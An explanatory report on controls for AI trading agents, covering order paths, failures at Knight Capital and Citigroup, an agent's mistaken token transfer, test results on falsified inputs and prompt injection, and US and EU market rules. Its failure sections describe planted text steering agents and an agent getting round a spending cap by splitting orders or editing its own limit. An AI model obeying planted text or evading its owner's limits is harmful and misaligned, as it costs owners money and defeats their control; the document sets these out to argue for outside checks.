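# Minimum controls for AI trading agents

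## What is an AI trading agent, and where does its money move?

An AI trading agent is a system in which a language model chooses orders or transfers and ordinary software carries them out, without a person deciding each step. The owner is the person or firm whose capital the agent trades. Some agents buy and sell shares through a brokerage account, while others move tokens from a crypto wallet. Robinhood (2026), a US retail broker, opened its platform to customers' own agents on 27 May and warned at the launch that the agents' strategies can move quickly and "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

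Automated trading is much older than language models. In a fixed-rule trading algorithm, a programmer writes the condition and the action in code, so anyone who reads the code can work out what order a given price will produce. An agent has no such rules to read. Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post for FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, describes AI agents as systems that plan and act towards goals "without predefined rules or logic programming". *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, distinguishes older machine-learning models, which only predict a price or a return, from agents, which repeatedly take in market information, store past experience, reason about a decision, execute it and adjust to the result.

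In practice, an AI trading agent can differ little from an ordinary trading program. One of the sample instructions in Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* is to buy $100 of a stock every time it falls by 2% or more in a day, which ten lines of code could do. Code would check the condition by comparing two numbers, whereas a language model reads text containing the numbers and generates a response that is usually, but not always, correct.

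A chatbot that only advises may use the same model as a trading agent, but its answer goes to a person, who decides whether to place the order. Giving the chatbot tools and credentials turns it into an agent. Some systems fall in between. Anand and Bautzer report in *Les banques de Wall Street multiplient les assistants numériques* that agents at the Swiss bank UBS can place trades and complete transfers once an adviser and a client have agreed on the transaction. Because people choose the trade, the UBS system falls outside the definition above, although its software can move money.

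### How many people use them

Robinhood's customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July 2026, according to The Information. In its second-quarter results of 29 July, Robinhood (2026) reported that nearly 100,000 customers had such accounts, which held over $100 million in total. That is roughly $1,000 per customer, and these customers make up about 0.35% of the broker's 28.4 million funded customers. Agents could trade only shares at first, but by the end of July they could also trade options and crypto.

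These counts predate a much wider release. On 29 September Robinhood released its own agents, with a choice of OpenAI or Anthropic models. Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that millions of users would have access. Many may not use the agents, but the July counts probably understate the number of agents trading by the end of the year.

Professional traders are more reserved. They expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while, St. Clair (2026) reported in November in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*. Some bankers expect faster change. Michael Roberts, who runs corporate and institutional banking at HSBC, said in a Bloomberg interview that banks might let agents execute trades within two years, as relayed in Al Bayan's *وكلاء الذكاء الاصطناعي يتداولون في السندات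 قريباً*. He added that humans must stay in the decision loop, so the agents he forecasts would be more limited than those a Robinhood customer can already set up. KPMG's June survey, which Anand and Bautzer cite, found that 51% of banks were testing AI agents, but that figure covers agents for any task, including client checks and paperwork.

### The path of a stock order

Suppose an owner puts $5,000 in an account and gives the agent the instruction quoted above, to buy $100 of a certain stock whenever it drops 2% in a day. The stock closed yesterday at $50.00 and now trades at $48.90, a fall of 2.2%. The order then travels as follows.

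1. **Data.** The agent's program, which may be a desktop application such as Claude or ChatGPT or the owner's own code, collects prices and balances and perhaps some news. It puts them into the model's context, the running text from which the model produces its next output.
2. **Model.** The model produces a tool call. This is a short piece of structured text that names a function and fills in its inputs: buy, this stock, $100, at the market price. No money has moved yet.
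3. **Connection.** The agent's program sends the call to the broker through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI agents to outside services. The broker's MCP server publishes a list of functions the agent may call, receives the calls and returns the results as text. The program can hold the call back and ask the owner first.
4. **Gateway.** The broker's system checks the credentials, the account and the available funds, and turns the call into an order. It can refuse at this step for any reason that the broker has written into its code.
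5. **Venue.** The broker routes the order to an exchange or, for many US retail orders, to a trading firm that fills it directly. The venue can reject an order that breaks its own rules. Otherwise it matches the order with a seller, and from then on the trade binds both sides.
6. **Clearing and settlement.** A clearing firm works out who owes what, and shares and cash change hands, in the US normally one business day later. At Robinhood a sister company of the broker does the clearing.

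An order's point of action is the last step at which someone can still refuse it. For the owner and the broker, that step is the gateway. An unfilled order at the venue can still be cancelled, but after a match the only remedy is an opposite trade at whatever price the market then offers. Clearing happens after the match, too late to protect anyone from a bad order.

The errors the gateway catches depend on what it checks. If the model writes an order for 100 shares when the owner meant $100 worth, the order costs $4,890. The account holds $5,000, so a check on available funds lets the order through, but a cap on the size of a single order would stop it.

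The price of a trade depends on the type of order and the offers available. A venue keeps an order book, which lists the waiting offers to buy and sell at each price. A market order takes the best offers in the book until it is filled. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept, and any part that can't be filled at that price or better waits in the book. Say sellers offer 100 shares at $48.90, 300 at $49.00 and 600 at $49.40. A market order for 1,000 shares takes all of them at an average of $49.23, so the buyer pays $330 more than if every share had sold at $48.90. Traders call that difference slippage. A limit order at $49.00 would have bought 400 shares and left the order for the other 600 waiting.

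Research on trading agents often leaves out transaction costs and order execution. Xia and colleagues found 80 studies that test a complete trading loop. Of these, 47 state their transaction costs and 47 specify how orders are executed. Returns from studies that omit these details are weak evidence of what an agent would earn or lose through a real gateway.

### The path of a crypto trade

A crypto trade can happen without a broker. For example, an agent might swap 500 dollar-pegged tokens for ether on a decentralised exchange, which is a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that runs when somebody sends it a transaction. The model again produces a tool call, which the agent's program turns into a transaction request specifying the contract, function, tokens, amounts and network fee.

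A wallet then signs the request with a private key, the secret number that controls an address on the blockchain. The signature is the first point of action, and it grants far more power than a broker's login because the network accepts any valid signature as full authority to move the funds, regardless of who made it or why. If the key is stored in the same program as the agent, signing adds no real check. A separate device or service that holds the key can test each request against fixed rules and refuse to sign.

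The smart contract is the second point of action. A swap contract typically lets the buyer set a minimum amount to receive and cancels the whole trade if it cannot deliver that much, which limits slippage as a limit order does. The owner can also keep the funds in an account that is itself a smart contract, with a daily cap or a list of permitted destinations. The account rejects any transaction that breaks those rules, even if the signature is valid.

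Once the network has confirmed the trade, there is no clearing firm to contact. On Ethereum and similar networks, an owner also often signs an approval that stays in force after a trade and lets a contract take tokens from the wallet later without a new signature. The point of action for those later transfers is the approval, which may be months old.

### Instructions in the prompt and controls outside the model

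An owner can write "never put more than $500 into one stock" into the agent's prompt, and the agent will mostly comply. But the model's context holds both that sentence and whatever the agent has read since, such as news articles, forum posts, and an anonymous developer's description of a new token. A stranger can plant an instruction in any of these, an attack known as prompt injection. AI companies train their models to give the owner's instructions priority over text from elsewhere, which makes the agent less likely to obey the stranger but doesn't guarantee that it won't. A long context or an ambiguous phrase can also cause the agent to break the limit, even without an attacker.

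A control outside the model is a check that code or a platform runs and that the model cannot rewrite, skip or switch off. For example, code can multiply quantity by price and reject the order if the result is over 500, regardless of what the model has read.

Robinhood's launch announcement contains an example of each kind of control. For the credit card that agents can use, the owner sets a spending limit that only the owner controls, and can require manual approval of every purchase. The limit applies whatever the model does. For trades, Robinhood wrote that agents will preview orders "when appropriate", and it warns on its help page that an agent told to act without approval can trade without confirmation. As Robinhood describes it, the preview depends on what the owner told the agent and on whether the agent follows those instructions.

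How secure a check is depends on whether the agent can change it, as well as on where it runs. Robinhood lists coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor among the platforms that can connect to its accounts, and these tools can edit files and run commands on the owner's computer. If the agent has permission to change a script on that computer, a spending limit in the script is no more secure than one written in the prompt. Whether the agent can change the check matters at every point of action on the two paths.

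| Point of action | Who controls it | When it is outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation in the agent's program | Owner or AI platform | When the agent cannot change the setting or answer the question itself |
| Broker's gateway | Broker | Always, for the rules the broker enforces there |
| Trading venue | Exchange or trading firm | Always, but the owner cannot set the rules |
| Wallet signature | Holder of the private key | When the key and the signing rules are out of the agent's reach |
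| Smart contract | Whoever can change its settings | When the agent's key cannot change them |

A second language model that reviews the first does not pass the test by itself. TradingAgents, one of the systems in the survey by Xia and colleagues, divides trading and risk control among several cooperating agents. Such a reviewer may well catch mistakes, but it also works from text, so it can be misled by the same text that misled the first model.

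Code checks only what somebody thought to measure. If the cap is $100 per order, it will pass twenty foolish orders of $100 each. It also cannot apply an instruction such as "avoid companies with accounting trouble", which belongs in a prompt. Owners therefore have good reason to write careful prompts, but a prompt can't be relied on to limit losses.

### How much a position can lose

How much protection the owner needs depends on what the agent may hold. A share bought with the owner's own cash can fall to zero and no further, so the loss ends at the price paid. Other positions behave differently:

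- A **short position** is a bet on a falling price. The trader borrows 100 shares, sells them at $50 and has to buy them back later. If the price has gone to $80 by then, the loss is $3,000, and since a share price has no ceiling, neither has the loss.
- **Leverage** means trading with more than one's own money. With $5,000 of savings and a $5,000 loan, a 10% fall in the shares costs $1,000, or 20% of the savings. A fall of more than half leaves a debt.
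- **Margin** is the collateral that a broker demands for a loan or a short position. When losses eat into it, the broker can ask for more money or sell the positions.
- An **option** is a right to buy or sell at a fixed price up to a set date. The buyer can lose what the option cost. Someone who sells an option to buy shares, without owning those shares, faces the same unlimited loss as a short seller.

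The maximum loss of a position is the most it can lose under its contract terms. Exposure is the market value of the open positions plus the orders that could still fill. The two can differ widely. For example, an option sold for $200 may look small in the account but still cost its seller many thousands of dollars. A separate account with $1,000 in it limits the loss to $1,000 only if the agent cannot borrow, sell short or sell uncovered options.

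### What "minimum" means

Ruppert's post for FINRA lists risks of AI agents, including that they may act without human approval, exceed the authority the user intended, and reason in ways that are hard to audit. The post does not prescribe a set of controls, and FINRA states that it creates no new requirements and that existing FINRA rules continue to apply.

Here, a minimum set of controls means the smallest set that caps the loss from every identified failure and includes a way to stop each failure without the agent's cooperation. A disconnect button alone does not cap the loss, because the money may be gone before anyone presses it, and a spending limit alone lets a faulty agent continue until it has used up the whole allowance.

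The standard is modest. An agent can meet it and still lose all the money its owner allotted to it, and the standard offers no assurance against failures that nobody has described yet. The controls it requires also depend on the agent. An agent that can only buy shares with deposited cash needs fewer controls than one that can sell options, because the first can't lose more than its deposit.

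## How do trading agents fail?

Any automated trading program can send orders in a loop because of a software fault, work from a wrong record of its positions or market prices, lose its connection, or have its credentials stolen. A language model can also misread an instruction, act on false or planted text, or pursue its goal by means the owner has forbidden. These seven failures need different checks.

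Two failures at large financial firms, one caused by software and one by a typing error, are unusually well documented because regulators investigated them and published the details. Neither involved a language model, but an agent could fail in the same ways.

### Runaway software: Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. For about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, its order router traded shares that nobody had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US securities regulator's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), describes the events that led to the failure, which began nine years before the loss.

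The router split each incoming "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent those to the exchanges. It contained an old routine named Power Peg, which counted the shares already traded and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code, after which Power Peg would have kept sending child orders indefinitely if anything had started it. Knight could have found this problem by retesting Power Peg after the change, but it did not.

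In July 2012 Knight wrote new router code for a New York Stock Exchange retail-order programme. The code reused a yes-or-no order setting, called a flag, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. The firm had no written procedure requiring a second technician to review the work. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have caught the missed server and prevented the event.

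The next chance to catch the fault came on the morning of the failure. From 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that referred to the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The market opened at 9:30, so anyone who followed up the first e-mail would have had almost an hour and a half to find the fault or keep the router switched off.

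After the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg on 212 parent orders and kept sending child orders for each. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but the router never received that information. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it, and no procedure for halting the router when its output was abnormal. Either could have ended the failure early. A cap on order size would probably have helped little, because the router made 4 million trades for 397 million shares, or about 100 shares per trade.

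The unexplained positions accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit that no software enforced. Senior staff saw them growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not show the limits or generate alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. If Knight had set a firm-wide capital cap and linked it to the router, the router would have stopped at the cap. Knight already had an automatic shutdown, triggered by losses, for some of one trading group's strategies, but nothing similar for the router.

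Staff then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had given its technology staff no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. When the orders stopped, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. Knight eventually lost nearly 40 times as much on these positions as the $12 million it agreed to pay to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013).

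### A mistaken order: Citigroup, 2022

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order to sell $444 billion. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) later fined the firm £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33.9 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe which controls worked.

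The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the value in dollars. One unit cost $7,684.40. The trader then checked the size of the order in a field that relied on an outside price feed. The feed was unavailable, so the system used a default price of −1 and the field displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected to see. Other fields displayed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

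A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible at a time. According to the PRA, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest were soft blocks. The trader overrode all the soft blocks with one click, without scrolling down. One of them concerned the total value of the basket, but because of the missing price feed it showed only that the system could not find the value. A second pop-up showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

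| Stage | Value of the orders |
|---|---|
| Basket as entered | $444 billion |
| Left after the hard blocks | $196 billion |
| Accepted by the trading algorithm | $189 billion |
| Not suspended during trading | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

The algorithm's schedule spread the sales over the rest of the day, which gave the trader time to notice the error. At 9:07, eleven minutes after placing the order, the trader looked at a separate risk screen, which showed a short position of $800 million and rising instead of the expected long position of about $1.1 billion. The trader cancelled the order at 9:10, after several attempts. Citigroup lost $48 million. An index of continental European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

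The hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket, but the soft blocks stopped none of it. The most important limit, a hard block on the total value of a basket, was missing in London. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and the FCA found that the same block in London would have cancelled every order. Citigroup had also loosened a control that suspended trading in a stock after a sharp price move. It raised the threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and did not review it again until after the incident.

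Human monitoring added little protection. The desk covering for absent colleagues did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. Its staff called other desks and read newswires to find out why the market was falling. A second team's system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team e-mailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

An agent can easily make the same mistake, since a tool call also has separate fields for quantity and value. A broker's warning reaches the agent as text. If the agent can waive the warning and resend the order, the warning is a soft block, and the owner may never see it.

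### Wrong records of positions and prices

A trading agent relies on the description of its account that the program puts into the model's context. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when that description is false. The researchers gave each agent $5,000 of simulated money and replayed one month of prices for about 100 large US stocks. The "procedural" agent followed fixed steps of analysis, decision and execution, while the model in the "adaptive" agent chose which tools to use and when. The researchers falsified the holdings shown to the agents but left the true record of trades intact.

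At every step, false data showed the procedural agent still holding a certain position, no matter how much it had sold, so it kept selling. Once the real shares were gone, each further sale added to a short position in a rising market. The agent had gained 0.91% over the month with correct data, but it lost 61.02% with the false holdings, and the average size of its positions rose from 20.78% of its capital to 646.86%.

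The adaptive agent read that it held none of a certain stock, so it kept buying more. The stock went up, and the agent's return rose from 7.81% to 9.83%. An owner who watched only the profit would have seen an improvement, but the agent's largest holding had also grown from 39% of the portfolio to 63%.

The experiment probably overstates what a retail customer would lose. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) notes that US rules limit initial borrowing against stocks to two dollars of shares for each dollar of capital, so a US broker should refuse orders long before positions reach six times capital. The test also left out fees and slippage, covered a single month, and assumed that someone could alter the agent's data. The mechanism is still convincing, because the agents' trades were reasonable given the holdings they read. A better model would have worked from the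 same false data. Comparing the agent's record with the broker's, known as reconciliation, would have exposed the mismatch after the first trade.

Yan and colleagues also added fake trades to the files where the agents kept their history. The damage was less dramatic. The adaptive agent's return fell from 7.81% to 1.88% and the procedural agent's from 0.99% to −0.17%, but neither took extreme positions. An owner could easily mistake such a result for an ordinary bad month.

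An agent can also lose track of its holdings even when nobody has altered its record of them. In another test, the researchers supplied false prices through the agent's data connection. The agent bought nine Apple shares during an invented crash and sold them the next day. On the third day it chose to do nothing, on the mistaken premise that it still held the shares.

Old or artificial prices can cause losses without an attacker. In October 2011, ten months before its router failed, Knight ran a weekend disaster drill with test data. One of its desks was still using the data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised Knight for not considering whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

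### A misread request: Lobstar Wilde, 2026

Lobstar Wilde is an AI agent that trades crypto and posts on the social network X. On 22 February 2026, an X user asked it for 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. The agent sent him 52.4 million LOBSTAR tokens, which was everything it held and about 5% of the token's total supply. HodlFM (2026), a crypto news site, quotes a later post in which the agent said it had tried to send four dollars and "accidentally sent him my entire holdings".

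Accounts of the size and cause of the loss differ. HodlFM puts the market value of the tokens at about $442,000, while Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, puts it at roughly $250,000. The recipient sold them at once for a little over $40,000, so the agent could not have raised either amount by selling them all quickly. Sikder attributes the transfer to a software bug that multiplied the intended number of tokens by 1,000. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an incident database entry with partly AI-generated text, attributes it to a misreading of the request.

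A thousandth of the tokens would have been worth between $250 and $440, not the four dollars in the agent's post. The bug alone doesn't explain the transfer, and the cause remains uncertain. A limit on the size of each transfer, enforced where the wallet signs transactions, would have stopped it whatever the cause.

Nobody stole a key or broke into the wallet, so the loss was the fault of the agent or its software. In ordinary key theft, a thief copies a private key from the owner's computer and empties the wallet, and the loss would have happened even with the agent switched off. Press reports of "hacked" agents can mix key theft with agent faults, and a count that includes key theft exaggerates how often agents fail. Some cases are both, such as when a planted message tricks an agent into revealing its own key.

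### False and planted input

False news can mislead a trading agent even when its account data is correct and its instruction is clear. Yan and colleagues first gave their adaptive agent genuine news, which raised its return from 7.81% to 11.59% and its largest single position from 39% to 80% of the portfolio. When they added invented stories to the feed, the return fell to 5.26%, but the largest position was still about 77%, nearly twice its size without news. Given the same false stories, the procedural agent never put more than 19% into one stock.

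Other models have reacted more sharply. In a test in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), three language models sold an entire position after one fake headline.

Yan and colleagues also altered the agents' instructions so that buy and sell signals pointed the wrong way. The adaptive agent's trades rose from 47 to 391 in the month, and at one point almost all its invested money was in one stock. Its return fell to 0.89%. The procedural agent traded about as often as before, and its return fell only from 0.91% to 0.57%. The researchers call this prompt injection, but they edited the instructions directly. An attacker who plants text in a news article has less control, so the result is closer to an upper bound for that kind of attack.

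Options give an attacker a subtler target, because the amount at risk can change while the direction of the trade stays the same. Wang and Saxena work through an example with put options, which give their buyer the right to sell shares at a fixed price:

1. An agent expects a share not to fall below $100. It sells a put at $100, which obliges it to buy 100 shares at that price if the buyer chooses.
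2. To limit its loss, it also buys a put at $95. It receives $1 per share for the pair.
3. The most it can lose is the $5 gap between the two prices minus the $1 received, or $400 for 100 shares.
4. A planted article describes the second put as a waste of money, and the agent leaves it out.
5. If the share falls to zero, the agent now loses $99 per share, or $9,900.

Both versions bet that the share price will hold, so checking whether the agent is betting on a rise or a fall finds nothing unusual. Only calculating the maximum loss reveals the difference. The example is a hypothetical calculation.

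### Stolen credentials, forbidden means and lost connections

A thief with a copy of the agent's credentials can send orders that the broker cannot easily tell from the agent's own, and the agent may keep working normally. The broker's or the blockchain's records will contain trades that are missing from the agent's log. Comparing the two is reliable only if the log is unaltered, so the agent should not be able to edit it.

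An agent may pursue its goal by forbidden means, getting around a rule it understands. Suppose an owner forbids orders above $500 and asks the agent to buy $2,000 of a stock by the end of the day. The agent might send four $500 orders, which follows the wording of the rule but defeats its purpose. If it can edit files, it might raise the limit itself. According to Ruppert, a related failure can occur when developers reward a model for the wrong thing in training, because the model can then score well while making decisions that harm investors or markets.

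None of the losses described above had this cause. Rule-breaking is weak evidence of it, because faulty software breaks rules too. Many of Knight's runaway orders were short sales, and the firm broke the law by neither marking them as short nor arranging to borrow the shares. An agent's behavior after a refusal is better evidence, because an agent working around a limit changes its request until it passes, whereas an ordinary fault tends to repeat the same request.

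A lost connection leaves open positions exposed to the market with nobody managing them. If the connection drops after an agent sends an order to buy $100 of a stock but before the broker's reply arrives, the agent also has no way to tell whether the order went through. It may buy twice if it resends the order, or it may not own the stock if it treats the order as filled.

Missing a message can cost as much as losing the connection. In May 2018, Citigroup's London broker had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so the trades would cancel out. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its size limit. Staff saw the rejected purchase and resubmitted part of it, but didn't notice the rejected sale until after the closing auction ended. The purchase went through alone and pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning. The firm lost $2.7 million,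 according to the PRA.

### The first sign of each failure

Profit and loss is often a late or misleading sign of failure, as with the adaptive agent with the false holdings. Most failures show up sooner as a mismatch between two records, such as the instruction and the order, or the agent's log and the broker's. The table assumes that software outside the model compares these records.

| Failure | First sign |
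|---|---|
| Software fault or runaway loop | Orders continue after the instruction behind them is complete, or their number jumps |
| Wrong record of positions or prices | The agent's holdings or cash differ from the broker's, or a price is missing, old or different from a second source |
| Misread instruction | The amount, unit, asset or recipient in the request does not match the instruction |
| False or manipulated input | Trading or concentration jumps after the agent reads something that no second source confirms, or an option order's maximum loss rises |
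| Stolen credentials | The broker or blockchain records an order, transfer or login that the agent's log lacks |
| Goal pursued by forbidden means | Altered versions of a request follow its refusal, or someone finds a limit or setting changed without the owner's approval |
| Lost connection | A reply or regular status message fails to arrive, and the status of an order is unknown |

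## What do market rules require, and of whom?

US and European rules already require brokers and trading firms to have several of the checks that Knight and Citigroup lacked. But the owner of an agent is usually neither a broker nor a trading firm.

### The US rule for brokers

The main US rule is Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule. Before the SEC adopted it in November 2010, some brokers let fast-trading customers send orders to exchanges under the broker's identifier without passing through the broker's systems. If such a customer could not pay for a trade, the broker had to. Under the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), a broker with direct access to an exchange or an alternative trading system, which is a private venue that matches orders, must check its customers' orders as well as its own. The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*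 contains the text. The broker must have controls reasonably designed to:

- reject orders that would exceed credit or capital thresholds, which the broker sets in advance for each customer and for itself;
- reject orders whose price or size is outside set bounds, and orders that look like duplicates;
- reject orders that break a legal requirement that applies before an order goes out, or that involve securities the customer may not trade;
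- restrict access to its trading systems to persons and accounts that it has approved;
- send immediate reports of completed trades to its surveillance staff.

The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", with one narrow exception. According to the National Law Review's summary of SEC staff guidance from April 2014, a broker may hand specific regulatory controls to a client only if the client is itself a broker-dealer, is better placed to run them and is not trading for its own account. A broker may buy its risk software from an independent supplier, but it cannot leave the credit threshold to a script on the customer's computer or to the company that makes the model. US law therefore already requires a control outside the model for orders that use a broker's market access.

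The rule leaves the numerical thresholds to each broker, but requires the broker to review its controls at least once a year and have its chief executive certify them. The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule, partly because no software enforced the firm's account limit.

The rule's purpose also limits how much it can protect an agent's owner. According to FINRA's *Market Access*, brokers must control these risks to avoid jeopardising their own finances, other market participants, the integrity of trading or the stability of the financial system. The credit threshold limits the broker's exposure. If a customer pays $5,000 in cash for shares that then become worthless, the customer loses the full amount, but the broker loses nothing and a $5,000 threshold has worked as intended.

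### The European rule for trading firms

The European counterpart, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, covers more of an algorithm's life cycle, including testing. The UK kept a version of it after leaving the EU. RTS 6 binds investment firms engaged in algorithmic trading. MiFID II, the EU's main securities law, defines this as trading in which a computer algorithm determines details of orders, such as timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. A language model that chooses orders for an investment firm already fits this definition.

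Before using or substantially updating an algorithm, a firm must test it in an environment separate from live trading, and a person designated by senior management must approve its release. The first live trades must stay within preset limits. From then on, every order must pass price, value and volume checks, and the firm must cap the number of messages it sends to the venue. It must also have a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a member of staff turns the strategy back on. The throttle requirement addresses the kind of loop that ran at Knight for 45 minutes.

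Both the trader in charge and an independent risk function must monitor the trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of the event. If the firm wants to send an order that its own controls have blocked, the risk function must verify the exception and a designated person must authorise it. The firm must also reconcile its trading logs with the records of its venues, brokers and clearing firms.

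Article 12 requires firms to have a "kill functionality" that lets them, in an emergency, immediately withdraw some or all of their unfilled orders from every venue to which they are connected. Firms must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, so that they can withdraw the orders of a single algorithm. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, clarified that firms need not connect all their systems to one button, provided they can withdraw the orders at once (ESMA, 2017).

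A kill function cancels orders without closing positions, so it would have stopped Knight's trading but left the firm with every unwanted position it had already built up. Rule 15c3-5 does not expressly require a kill function, although a US broker could hardly call its controls reasonable if it had no way to stop orders from going out.

RTS 6 probably does not cover a private person's agent. Someone trading their own savings through an ordinary online broker is not normally an investment firm, and MiFID II's definition of algorithmic trading excludes systems that only route orders. If the customer's software makes all the decisions and the broker's system only passes on the orders, then, as the definitions are worded, neither the customer nor the broker is engaged in algorithmic trading as an investment firm. The broker would still have its general duties to manage risk and the trading venue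 would still have to run its own checks, but nobody would have to test the agent.

### A retail customer's agent at a US broker

The agent in the earlier example has $5,000 in a cash account and buys $100 of a stock, now at $48.90, each time the price falls 2% in a day. If the broker sends the agent's orders to an exchange, Rule 15c3-5 applies.

| What the agent does | Must the broker's controls stop it? |
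|---|---|
| Orders $50,000 of shares | Yes, the order exceeds any credit threshold suited to a $5,000 cash account |
| Offers $489 for each $48.90 share | Yes, the price is far outside any reasonable bound |
| Sends the same $100 order 40 times in a few seconds | They should, though the broker decides what counts as a duplicate |
| Orders 100 shares instead of $100 worth | Probably not, since $4,890 is an ordinary size and the account can pay |
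| Puts all $5,000 into one stock after reading a false headline | No |
| Trades all day and loses a little each time | No |

The broker has no duty to check an order against the customer's instructions to the agent, and it usually cannot, because those instructions are in the customer's own program. The customer has to choose the agent, write its instructions, set any tighter limits and watch what it does. Robinhood divides responsibility the same way by letting customers decide whether the agent can trade without confirmation.

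For some orders, even the first row of the table depends on rules other than Rule 15c3-5. The SEC defines market access as access to an exchange or an alternative trading system. When a retail broker passes an order to a trading firm that fills it from its own holdings, the order reaches neither. If the trading firm instead sends the order to an exchange, the firm must check it, but the firm's customer is the broker, not the person with $5,000. In both cases the retail broker checks available funds, because US credit rules require customers to pay for their shares and because it doesn't want to cover a shortfall. The definition also covers only securities, so Rule 15c3-5 does not apply when an agent buys bitcoin through the same broker.

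Before a customer can trade options, a US broker must approve the account after looking into the customer's finances, knowledge and experience. An experienced customer can then connect an agent that nobody has examined, and the agent trades under the customer's approval.

The broker's duties grow if the broker supplies the agent. A customer who brings their own agent receives no recommendation from the broker. The agents that Robinhood released in September 2026 are its own product. If the trades they choose count as recommendations or advice, Robinhood or an affiliated adviser must act in the customer's best interest. The SEC's examiners are likely to look at this question soon. According to the National Law Review's *When the Call Is Coming From Inside the Machine*, their priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, published on 23 October 2026, include firms that offer automated advice and recommendations,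 and firms' policies for monitoring AI in trading functions.

### Who is liable for the agent's trades

An AI agent is not a legal person, so someone else must be legally responsible for its trades. Between the customer and the broker, that is nearly always the customer. US brokers' customer agreements typically treat an order sent with the customer's credentials as the customer's own, and they require the customer to pay any losses beyond the money in the account.

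Under the US E-Sign Act of 2000, a court cannot refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent took part in forming it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound. Attribution is easy when the agent misreads its instructions, because the customer chose the agent and gave it access. Attribution is hard when a thief sends an order with stolen credentials, and the customer can dispute the trade. Prompt injection falls between these cases because a stranger caused the order, but the customer's own agent sent it with valid credentials and within its permissions. The broker therefore has a good argument that the customer authorised it.

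Few mistaken trades can be undone. US exchanges may cancel a trade as "clearly erroneous", but only if its price was far from the market price. If an agent is supposed to buy $100 worth of a stock and instead buys 100 shares at the market price of $48.90, the trade stands.

A customer could try to recover the loss from the AI company or the broker. AI companies' terms of use commonly disclaim responsibility for what their models produce and cap any damages. A claim against the broker would usually go to FINRA arbitration, where the broker could point to its published warnings. The SEC can fine a broker for deficient controls, as it fined Knight, but a fine does not by itself repay the customer.

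A financial firm that runs a trading agent for itself or for clients is responsible for it. Under RTS 6, an investment firm remains fully responsible for its obligations even when it buys or outsources its trading software. In October 2026, FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, said FINRA wants each firm to have people who are accountable for the models and their results (IT Brew, *How FINRA is using AI*).

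### The same agent on a decentralised exchange

Suppose the customer now gives the agent $5,000 of dollar-pegged tokens and connects it to a decentralised exchange. No broker handles the order, so Rule 15c3-5 doesn't require anyone to check it. MiCA, the EU's regulation of crypto markets, also excludes services that are fully decentralised and have no intermediary, though lawyers disagree about how many exchanges qualify.

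If the agent swaps $4,890 of tokens instead of $100 worth, the network carries out the swap. If it sends the $100 order 40 times, the network carries out all 40, though a US broker's duplicate check should catch the repeats. There are no surveillance staff to receive a report and no arbitration panel to hear a complaint. The developers of the exchange's code may be anonymous, and the code executed the transaction as signed. The owner bears the loss unless they can prove a defect or fraud and find the person behind it.

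The owner therefore has to build any limits into the wallet's signing rules or a smart contract. Fraud, sanctions and tax law still apply to the owner's conduct, whether or not a trade goes through a broker, and a fund manager who runs the agent with clients' money still owes those clients the same duties.

### Guidance written with agents in mind

Regulators have begun to address agents directly, mostly without creating new duties. In its annual oversight report, FINRA (2025) included a section on generative AI for the first time. It suggested that brokers consider how to monitor which systems and data an agent can reach, where to put a human in the loop, how to track the agent's actions and decisions, and how to restrict its behaviour. Neither the report nor Ruppert's FINRA post of January 2026 requires any particular control.

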